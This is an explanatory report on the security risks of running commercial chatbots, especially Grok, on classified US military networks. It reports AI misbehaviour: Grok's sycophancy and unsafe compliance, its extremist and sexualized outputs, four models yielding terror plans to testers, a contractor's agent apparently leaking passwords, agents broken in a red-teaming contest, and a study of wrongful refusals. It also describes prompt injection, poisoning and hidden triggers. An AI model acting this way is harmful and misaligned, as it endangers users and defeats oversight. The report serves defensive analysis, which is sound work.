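# National security risks of putting a generative AI model on classified military networks

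## Classified networks and how chatbots came onto them

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, computer code or images in response to written requests. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) has been bringing commercial models onto its networks, including some that carry secret and top-secret information. The most relevant products are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. All four share some well-known faults. They state false things fluently, users can talk them out of their safety training, and they sometimes follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. A foreign intelligence service could exploit these faults, and others not yet discovered, inside a classified network. Grok has drawn the most public warnings, some of them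 from federal agencies, but the same concerns apply to every supplier's model.

### The networks and the gap around them

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, and the military runs separate networks for different levels of sensitivity. NIPRNet carries unclassified but often sensitive traffic and connects to the internet. SIPRNet, which the State Department also uses, carries information up to secret and offers email and web pages like an office intranet. JWICS carries top-secret material, including compartmented intelligence that only people admitted to a particular programme may see.

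SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they have no open connection to outside networks. An attacker abroad cannot reach a SIPRNet server from the internet and try passwords. But "air-gapped" is a loose term, because data crosses the gap all the time. Both networks span the world and would be useless if nothing new entered them.

Much of the data that moves between networks of different classification passes through a cross-domain solution, a guarded device or service that inspects it. The simplest kind works in only one direction. A transmitter on the less classified (low) side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the more classified (high) side, and there is no hardware to send anything back. Moving data from high to low is harder because a file must be checked for secrets, usually by filters and sometimes by a human reviewer as well. Such filters are good at catching malformed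 files and known malicious code, but a paragraph of ordinary English addressed to a chatbot falls into neither category.

People also carry data onto and off classified networks by hand, on discs and drives. In 2008 an infected flash drive, plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East, put spyware onto classified networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with authorized access, copied classified files onto removable media and gave them to WikiLeaks.

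Nearly all the software on a classified network comes from outside it, and administrators bring in both the programs and later fixes. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker quoted in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after a transfer to a classified one, if nobody reviewed it properly. He was not describing a known breach. A language model also comes from outside, as a very large file of numbers that is much harder to review than code.

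### Impact Levels

Large models run in data centres, and the Pentagon grades cloud data centres and services by Impact Level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates and authorizes them, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* lists four levels. IL2 covers public or non-critical information. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy restricts. IL5 covers the more sensitive part of that information, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to secret. There is no IL1, and IL3 was merged into IL4. Moving from IL5 to IL6 also means that users reach the service over SIPRNet instead of NIPRNet, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*.

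IL7 is less clearly defined. The Pentagon used the label in its 2026 announcements, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "semi-official". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) took it to cover top-secret and other highly sensitive information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) mentioned only "highly restricted data". An early edition of DISA's cloud security guide had a section on clouds above secret, but the agency deleted it "to alleviate confusion", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Oracle's description of its government clouds, relayed in Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026), listed Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and then top secret separately, without mentioning IL7. A statement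 that a company will deploy at IL7 therefore does not show whether its model will run on JWICS or on some other restricted system.

### What a deployed chatbot consists of

A chatbot relies on a file of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model splits its input into short pieces of text called tokens, uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights hold all of the model's knowledge and its style of response, so anyone who can alter them can alter its behaviour. Engineers cannot yet work out that behaviour by reading the weights, as they might by reading a program's source code. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again, and that training need not use what users type. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,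 2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it for training.

The operator adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes every conversation. It might set the model's role, forbid certain subjects or specify the format of reports. Two military offices can run the same model weights with different system prompts and get noticeably different assistants.

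Neither part contains this morning's intelligence, so the operator adds retrieval. Software searches a document store for passages relevant to the user's question and pastes them into the model's input for the model to use in its answer. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which works from a curated store of approved procedures. Other stores are far larger. The office that runs the Pentagon's central AI work has data efforts spanning 800 sources, and MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) quotes the office's deputy head, Andrew Mapes, telling the rest of the department to "expose your data".

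The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's question all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow some parts over others, but training does not enforce that order of priority the way a computer blocks one user from opening another's files.

Tools let a model do more than write. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a database query or an email to send, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back into the input. A model that works through a task in this way is an agent, and what it can do depends on the permissions its operator gives it. It is hard to establish how far the military already uses agents. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, counted hundreds of thousands of them on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform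 for unclassified work. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access who said users could not build agents there or connect the platform to an inbox. The release may count any chatbot with saved instructions as an agent.

A military example is the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir operates and analysts use to organize satellite imagery, drone footage and other intelligence. According to BBC interviews carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

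### From contracts to classified use

Accounts of how chatbots came onto classified networks often fail to distinguish between an agreement with a company, a security approval, a working installation and actual use, even though these have come months apart.

Anthropic's Claude models entered classified work through Palantir, and DefenseScoop reported that they were the only models from the four main suppliers to have done so when the Pentagon began its wider programme. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop agents for national security work and that the Pentagon did not name the missions. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, with Gemini as its only model at first. The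 platform runs at IL5 and is for unclassified work only.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on speeding up AI adoption. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* mentions it as the start of the present push. In a speech at SpaceX in Texas that month, Hegseth said that Grok would join Gemini and that leading models would soon run on every unclassified and classified network in the department. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated 9 February, concerned the unclassified platform. Later in February xAI and OpenAI each reached an agreement for classified systems. OpenAI's came just as the government was barring Anthropic (Harvey, *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth gave the department six months to stop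 using Claude.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for IL6 and IL7 with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined within hours. Microsoft and Amazon signed up largely to provide infrastructure, not chatbots. SpaceX is on the list because of Grok, whose supplier official papers and the press call xAI, SpaceX, SpaceXAI or Starshield AI, depending on the date and the contract. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some companies were still settling the details of their contracts. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace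 Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which is consistent with some companies not yet having full authorization in May.

Even on the unclassified side, ChatGPT and Grok did not open to GenAI.mil users until 31 August 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. The release came "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Both are cleared for IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Edwards had written in May that the platform already included xAI's model, mistaking an announced model for an installed one.

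The best public evidence that ChatGPT and Grok have been used on classified networks is a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on 10 September. According to Vincent, he told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it better than Claude, and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". Claude reached classified networks through Maven, so the remark suggests that both replacements have at least run there. Michael did not say how many users he meant or name a network, and he was defending his own policy, so the remark could describe either a trial or daily reliance.

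He also said that all Maven work had left Claude "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

| Model | Unclassified work on GenAI.mil | Agreement for classified networks | Public evidence of classified use |
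|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Never added | Through Palantir, before the 2026 agreements | Extensive, ended by 5 October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Since 31 August 2026 | February and May 2026 | Michael's remark about Maven users |
| Grok | Since 31 August 2026 | February and May 2026 | Michael's remark about Maven users |
| Gemini | Since 9 December 2025 | Spring 2026 | Testing only, as of June 2026 |

Mapes told Federal News Network that the department wants GenAI.mil itself to run at IL6 and IL7. A memorandum of 5 October 2026 orders a pilot of AI tools that help decide how to classify documents, with a first version due within 180 days. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, the name readers will see in newer official papers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office's programmes continue as before.

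### What the military hopes to gain

The Pentagon says its aims are to synthesize data faster, understand events better and make better decisions. It claimed in its May release that GenAI.mil had already cut many tasks "from months to days". Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force that builds such tools with military units, gave more specific figures at a conference in November 2026, according to MeriTalk. He said an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the Pentagon to DefenseScoop as "a world of paper" and expects much of the benefit to come from paperwork.

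These figures come from people who run the programme, and they measure time saved, not accuracy. Still, the demand looks real. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of about 3 million, and the BBC's sources described Claude as critical for sorting through vast amounts of information. Keeping models out also creates a security risk. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Staff who see such a difference will be tempted to take their work to a better tool, even one that no one has reviewed.

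### What an adversary wants and how it might get in

The air gap hinders some of an adversary's aims more than others. One aim may be to steal secrets. A chatbot with retrieval is an attractive place to look for them, since it gathers material from many files and its users' questions reveal what they are worried about. It can also produce secrets that no file contains. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described to MeriTalk a hypothetical model that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to assess which units are about to run into trouble. But the adversary has to get stolen information back out across the gap, where the defences are strongest.

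An attack that causes wrong decisions can help an adversary without sending any data back out of the network. For example, the model might leave a warning out of a one-page brief or rank the wrong building as a target. The adversary may not learn that the attack worked, which makes such an attack hard to steer but also hard to trace.

An adversary also doesn't need a way to get data back out of the network to cause a loss of service. It could try to make a model fail during a crisis, or give commanders good reason to distrust it. The removal of Claude gives some idea of how disruptive losing a model could be. It took from late February to early October 2026, even though top leadership made the decision and no enemy was involved. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

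Developers train large models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An adversary can therefore plant material there long before the military adopts a model, hoping to teach it a false belief or a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. What the model learns is stored in its weights, so it carries over when the model is installed on an air-gapped network.

Attackers can still reach a chatbot after it is installed, through the documents it reads. Intelligence networks collect what adversaries write, including intercepted messages, captured files and foreign news, and any of these can contain sentences meant for the chatbot rather than the analyst. The attacker doesn't have to break into the network, because the network collects the text as part of its normal work.

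The supplier holds the model's weights before delivery and prepares every later update. An adversary who recruits one of the supplier's engineers, or breaks into the systems used to build its models, could reach several military networks through a single change to a model. Most of the supplier's staff involved work outside military buildings.

Most publicly known compromises of JWICS came from people authorized to use it, and a chatbot could help such a person find in minutes what used to take weeks of searching. Careless users are also a risk. According to a WIRED investigation reported by IBTimes UK, a contractor connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet for about two months, and the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says the allegations are without merit.

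Because anyone can buy access to the commercial ChatGPT or Grok, an adversary can try thousands of hostile inputs there without the Pentagon seeing them, and keep the ones that work. How many would still work on a classified network depends on how much the military copy differs in its weights, system prompt and filters. The Pentagon's press release on ChatGPT Mil promises users "a familiar commercial experience", but that describes what they see on the screen and does not reveal how much any of these have changed.

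## Grok's public record and the warnings from federal agencies

Only some of Grok's public failures would carry over to a classified network. When the military installs its own copy of the model, it gets any faults in how the model itself responds, but not faults in the instructions or web pages that xAI built around it. Some incidents are also relevant because they show how carefully xAI controls changes to its products, and the military depends on xAI for updates.

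### Two failures of the system prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok's bot on the social network X began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. It brought this up in answer to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the company's explanation. According to xAI, someone bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and changed the bot's system prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the change.

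xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team watch the bot's answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorized change once before, in February 2025, when the bot briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

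A change to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation and needs no retraining. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cited two computer scientists who said someone would use this method to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for other effects. The May edit was so crude that users noticed at once. If the same person had told Grok to play down one kind of source on one country, users might not have noticed for months.

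Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot put outdated instructions back into its input. xAI's staff tried removing instructions to find the ones responsible, and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The others told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply, and to sound human and engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore wrote similar replies. The faulty version ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

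This account may be incomplete. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* described a different instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, which was apparently added to Grok's system prompt and later removed.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. That is only partly convincing. None of the three lines asks for praise of Hitler, and a model with firmer safety training should have withheld it whatever the tone of the thread. Musk himself wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model as well as its instructions. A military copy would run without X threads, but it would read documents, and an operator might quite reasonably ask it to match their style.

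The July failure also shows a gap in the fixes xAI had promised in May, which were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The July instructions got in through a software update that xAI evidently didn't test well enough to catch how it changed the bot's behaviour.

### Exposed chats and sexualized images

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited an August 2025 BBC report that hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results. A search engine can list a conversation only if it can open the page containing it, so the fault lay in how xAI's website handled chats, not in the model. Google cannot reach SIPRNet, so the same leak could not happen there, but a military operator would still have to keep users from seeing one another's chats.

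The sexualized images did more damage to Grok's reputation abroad. X users could ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted, and many asked it to undress the women and girls in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images within a few days around the turn of 2026. According to Warren's letter, more than 23,000 showed children. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, traced the problem to August 2024, when Grok's new image features were already producing explicit pictures of people who had not consented. Branch works for the advocacy group Public Citizen and argues against federal use of Grok, but the foreign reaction he describes is not in doubt. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access.

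Two safeguards must have failed for this to happen on such a scale. The model carried out the requests, and no filter reliably stopped either the requests or the finished pictures. In January Musk announced that xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers, which reduces the number of people who can make such requests but does not change how the model responds. A military assistant that handles only text would not include the image generator, so the timing of xAI's response is more informative for a security reviewer. Reports of the "undressing" requests had appeared by mid-2025, and Branch writes that xAI brought in fuller restrictions only after foreign regulators had opened investigations and two countries had imposed bans.

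### What the agencies reported

Almost everything the public knows about the agencies' warnings comes from one Wall Street Journal article, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The article relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the documents and quotes short passages from one document. It appeared on 27 February, the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its restrictions, when officials on both sides of that dispute had reasons to talk to the press.

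The firmest evidence is a report by the General Services Administration (GSA), because the Journal had some of its wording. GSA buys goods and services for much of the federal government, and its team concluded that Grok-4 fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use in federal agencies. The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* reports that verdict and the team's description of the model as "sycophantic and susceptible to corruption by biased data". A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The team also wrote that the failures were not confined to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

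"Unguarded" presumably means that the model was running without a protective system prompt or filter. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in August 2025 that the agency tests a model first with no system prompt, then with a normal one, then with a hostile one. Comparing the runs helps separate the model's own behavior from the effect of its instructions. That makes GSA's finding the most relevant of the warnings for a classified network, where the operator writes a new system prompt and the public product's prompt may be absent. But the passages made public contain no scores, so they don't show how often Grok failed or how far behind its rivals it was.

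People who had reviewed Grok in government also told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, which the newspaper defined as bad data corrupting the underlying data sets. Testers outside xAI probably could not have retrained Grok to measure that directly. More likely, they put slanted material into its input and checked whether it repeated the slant, which would fit both GSA's phrase about biased data and xAI's account of the July posts. If so, the tests would show more about how Grok treats the documents it reads than about what an enemy could teach it during training.

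The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects national security systems, carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024. According to the Journal's sources, it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, and this discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Nobody has said publicly what the concerns were. Grok 4 came out about eight months after the review. If the concerns were about the model's behaviour, later training may have removed them, but concerns about xAI's staff or working methods could still apply to a completely new model.

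The Pentagon's own AI office had also turned Grok down during the Biden administration. According to the Journal's sources, officials found it hard to trace xAI's training data. They thought that Grok fell short of federal standards for responsible AI and had weak guardrails, and that xAI had not done enough red-teaming, meaning attacks on its own product to find weaknesses. The complaints about training data and red-teaming concern the supplier's records and working habits, which buyers can check again whenever a new version arrives.

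Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February 2026. His team had sent memos up the chain of command that described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. People familiar with the matter said he resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought in the push to adopt AI. Johnson did not confirm this. When the Journal contacted him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations".

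The Journal's sources said that officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This may be the same trait that worried GSA, since a model that readily takes on a hostile role may also be easier for an attacker to steer.

Other models besides Grok also have weak refusals. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Dille (2026) wrote in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on all four had failed to prevent this. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO judged that the material could help someone carry out an attack. One success against each model does not show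 that they all fail equally often. Still, a reviewer who rejected Grok only because testers could get past its safety training would have to reject the other three as well.

### Clearance, assurances and the government version

GSA had cleared the same model five months before the Journal's article. After the July posts, its AI safety team and a group of data scientists examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the reported failures and find their cause. Based on the results, the office of GSA's chief data officer decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

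The White House had an interest in the outcome. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* describes emails obtained by WIRED in which Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's buying arm, told staff to contact a reseller about Grok "immediately". Both Grok models were soon on sale in GSA's online marketplace. Such pressure is a reason to examine the test results, though it does not make them wrong. GSA has given only a general description of what its team did.

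GSA's clearance and its later report may be compatible. The clearance allowed use within guidelines, and a sound system prompt might well keep Grok inside them. The later report criticized Grok's behaviour without such protection. Other possible explanations for the difference are that the second team used harder tests or that someone overruled doubts in the first round. For the military, the later report should count for more, because an adversary will look for times when the protection is missing or has failed.

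GSA's leaders disagreed about what to do. The Insider, retelling the Journal's article in Russian, reports that the head of the agency, Ed Forst, warned White House officials in late December 2025 and early January 2026 that Grok was too eager to please and too easily manipulated. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then contacted a senior xAI executive and was satisfied by his or her assurance that the company was working on the problems. Neither has said publicly which problems xAI was fixing or how anyone would check. GSA suspended Grok for its own staff for several months, but Gruenbaum told the Journal that his agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", probably meaning in GSA's catalogue of products that agencies may buy.

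When NBC News asked in July 2025 why xAI had received a contract so soon after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon replied that several leading models had produced questionable outputs and that it would manage the risks while it built prototypes. That answer was reasonable for prototypes, but it does not cover a model that analysts rely on when working with secret material.

Officials' most important defence is that the government runs a different Grok. Gruenbaum told colleagues this, according to NewsTarget's *Pentagon embraces Elon Musk's Grok AI despite internal warnings over safety risks* (2026). The site is a poor source, since it dates GSA's warnings to late 2023 and early 2024, well before Grok 4 existed. Better evidence comes from a court case over xAI's data centre near Memphis. In a sworn statement of June 2026, Cameron Stanley, who then ran the Pentagon's AI office, referred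 to a "Grok Gov Model" with "tailored functionality" for military planning, writing reports, forecasting supply needs and other work (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*).

An operator could supply much of that functionality with a system prompt, retrieval and software tools, without changing the public model's weights. The military copy would then be just as sycophantic as the public one. If xAI has retrained the model for government use, the military copy may behave better or worse, and someone would have to test that copy to find out. Neither Gruenbaum nor Stanley has said publicly whether xAI retrained the model.

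Stanley also said Grok contributed to strikes on Iran. If that is accurate, his statement is stronger evidence of classified use than Emil Michael's remark to reporters three months later. Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* quotes a government memo from the same case that lists Grok as one of three models able to support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. In both documents, officials argued that a court should not cut off the data centre's power supply, so they had an incentive to stress how much the military needs Grok.

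Civilian agencies have too little experience with Grok to provide much evidence about it. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* reviewed the government's 2025 inventories of AI use and found more than 400 entries that named a supplier. Three of them involved Grok, while 234 involved OpenAI's technology. The inventories usually leave out national security work. One of the few known users is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Branch reports that the lab was trying out Grok while the Department of Energy still listed the testing and impact assessment as in progress.

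### Senator Warren's ten questions

Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 15 March 2026, three weeks after the news that Grok would enter classified systems. She asked him for the following by 30 March:

1. a copy of the agreement with xAI on classified use;
2. the department's communications about it with Musk or anyone acting for him;
3. its communications about it with xAI's employees;
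4. the safeguards that keep Grok from leaking sensitive or classified information;
5. the safeguards that protect Grok from cyberattacks, including data poisoning;
6. whether the department had required fixes for the concerns that GSA and the NSA raised, with a summary of each concern and the agencies' correspondence;
7. whether it had required fixes for the concerns of its former chief of responsible AI;
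8. how it plans to integrate Grok into classified systems;
9. whether it will use Grok in critical operational systems, and what would keep Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions;
10. whether it has put Grok through the test and evaluation usual for other military purchases, and what those tests were.

No published reply is known, but later events partly answer a few of the questions. Stanley's sworn statement means the answer to the first half of question 9 is yes. On question 10, the Pentagon tested Grok before releasing it on GenAI.mil, but it has not published the results, and the tests concerned an unclassified platform. Questions 5, 6 and 7 remain open, and their answers would tell outsiders the most about whether anyone has dealt with the known faults.

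The letter adds no evidence of its own. Its footnotes mainly cite press reports, above all the Journal's article, and Warren groups together largely unrelated faults. For example, she cites the chats in Google's results as a sign that Grok might leak military secrets, but a badly designed web page is not evidence of how a model on SIPRNet would behave. Her questions are better than her list of incidents. Another group of Senate Democrats, led by Jon Ossoff, also wrote to Hegseth, but they asked mostly about offensive content and data privacy, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon's use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism*.

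### Which faults an isolated copy would keep

If a fault appears even without a system prompt, it most likely comes from the weights, and an isolated copy with the same weights will share it. Faults that depend on a public web page or a live feed from X cannot occur on an air-gapped network. The table sorts the incidents and warnings on that basis and marks those that show something about how xAI controls changes.

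| Fault or warning | Would the weights carry it over? | Did it depend on the public service? | What does it show about xAI's control of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and corruption by biased data (GSA, Grok 4) | Probably, unless xAI has retrained the model | No | Little |
| Unsafe compliance without safeguards (GSA, Grok 4) | Probably; military prompts and filters could mask it | No | Little |
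| Susceptibility to data poisoning (unnamed reviewers) | Probably | No | Possibly weak vetting of training data |
| System-prompt edit, May 2025 | No | Yes | One person could bypass review |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | In part: the readiness to echo its input | In part: the old instructions and the X threads | An update restored old instructions and xAI did not catch it beforehand |
| Chats in Google's results | No | Yes | Little about the model; careless handling of users' data |
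| Sexualized images | Only if the copy can make images | Largely | Slow response to known misuse |
| NSA review, November 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The word "probably" appears in the first three rows because it is hard to trace a model's habits to their source from outside. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models identical instructions to score AI policy documents on five subjects, including national security and civil rights. Grok typically put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single subject, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognize that a policy had several aims. When the models analysed a Biden-era rule on access to advanced AI, Grok treated it mainly as an export control and missed the cybersecurity and audit provisions that the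 other two identified. Such a habit would matter to an intelligence analyst, but the researchers could not say whether it came from Grok's training, its system prompt or the design of the product, and they warned that an update could change it.

The same uncertainty affects GSA's findings, which describe Grok 4 at the time of testing. xAI may since have trained the model to resist flattery and biased data, or may have accidentally made it worse. The May and July incidents are older, but they would still be relevant to a model with newer weights because they involved the company's procedures. An unauthorized edit to a public bot lasted only until users complained. On a classified network, far fewer people would see the answers, and most of them could not discuss them with outsiders.

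## Undiscovered flaws: what testers can rule out and what attackers can find

Testers found Grok's sycophancy because they looked for it. Every large model also has faults that nobody has thought to look for. Nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will do with an input unlike its training examples.

Testers can't try every input either. With a typical vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them, because some automated attacks use strings that no person would write. Testers therefore have to generalize from a sample.

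### What a clean test proves

If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95 in 100 such tests would produce at least one failure.

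The bound on the failure rate falls slowly as tests get longer. After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 queries. At a million queries a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. A platform like GenAI.mil, which has 1.7 million users, could plausibly receive that many queries, though classified networks have fewer users.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Failures per day at a million queries |
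|---|---|---|
| 221 | about 1.4 per cent | up to 13,600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 |

The first row uses the size of a real test. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a chatbot might wrongly refuse to answer. Experts can't easily write thousands of such questions, so the researchers also had models generate larger sets. They found that one of these sets contained made-up terms and questions with no possible answer.

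These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the calculated limit can also be too low. If the 3,000 trials are really 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, failures will tend to cluster, and the trials may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. Missed failures also matter. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles. Large tests use another model as the grader, which makes errors of its own. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied on a model alone, it often marked full answers as refusals because the violent content triggered its own safety training.

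A result also applies only to the configuration tested. In the same study, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 per cent of the veterans' questions with its reasoning mode off and 83 per cent with it on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank responses to 13 per cent of the questions, which the researchers attributed to filters around the model. A military operator might well remove such filters, leaving a system that had not been tested.

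### Why the bound fails against an adversary

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. That is reasonable for soldiers asking about maintenance schedules, but an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail and then uses only those. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A test of 3,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss the fault, and the bound on ordinary failures would be correct. An attacker who found one such input could still make the model fail every time that input reached it.

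A contest in March and April 2025 shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The security company Gray Swan AI offered prizes to anyone who could make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task in the contest. Attackers succeeded in 12.7 per cent of user sessions.

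The researchers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one try per task, the attacks made the models break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models. Two of the models had not been in the contest, so nobody had designed the attacks for them.

The workplaces were simulated and the models are now old. But the researchers found only a weak link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so stronger models alone are not a reason to expect the problem to go away.

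### The GAO test

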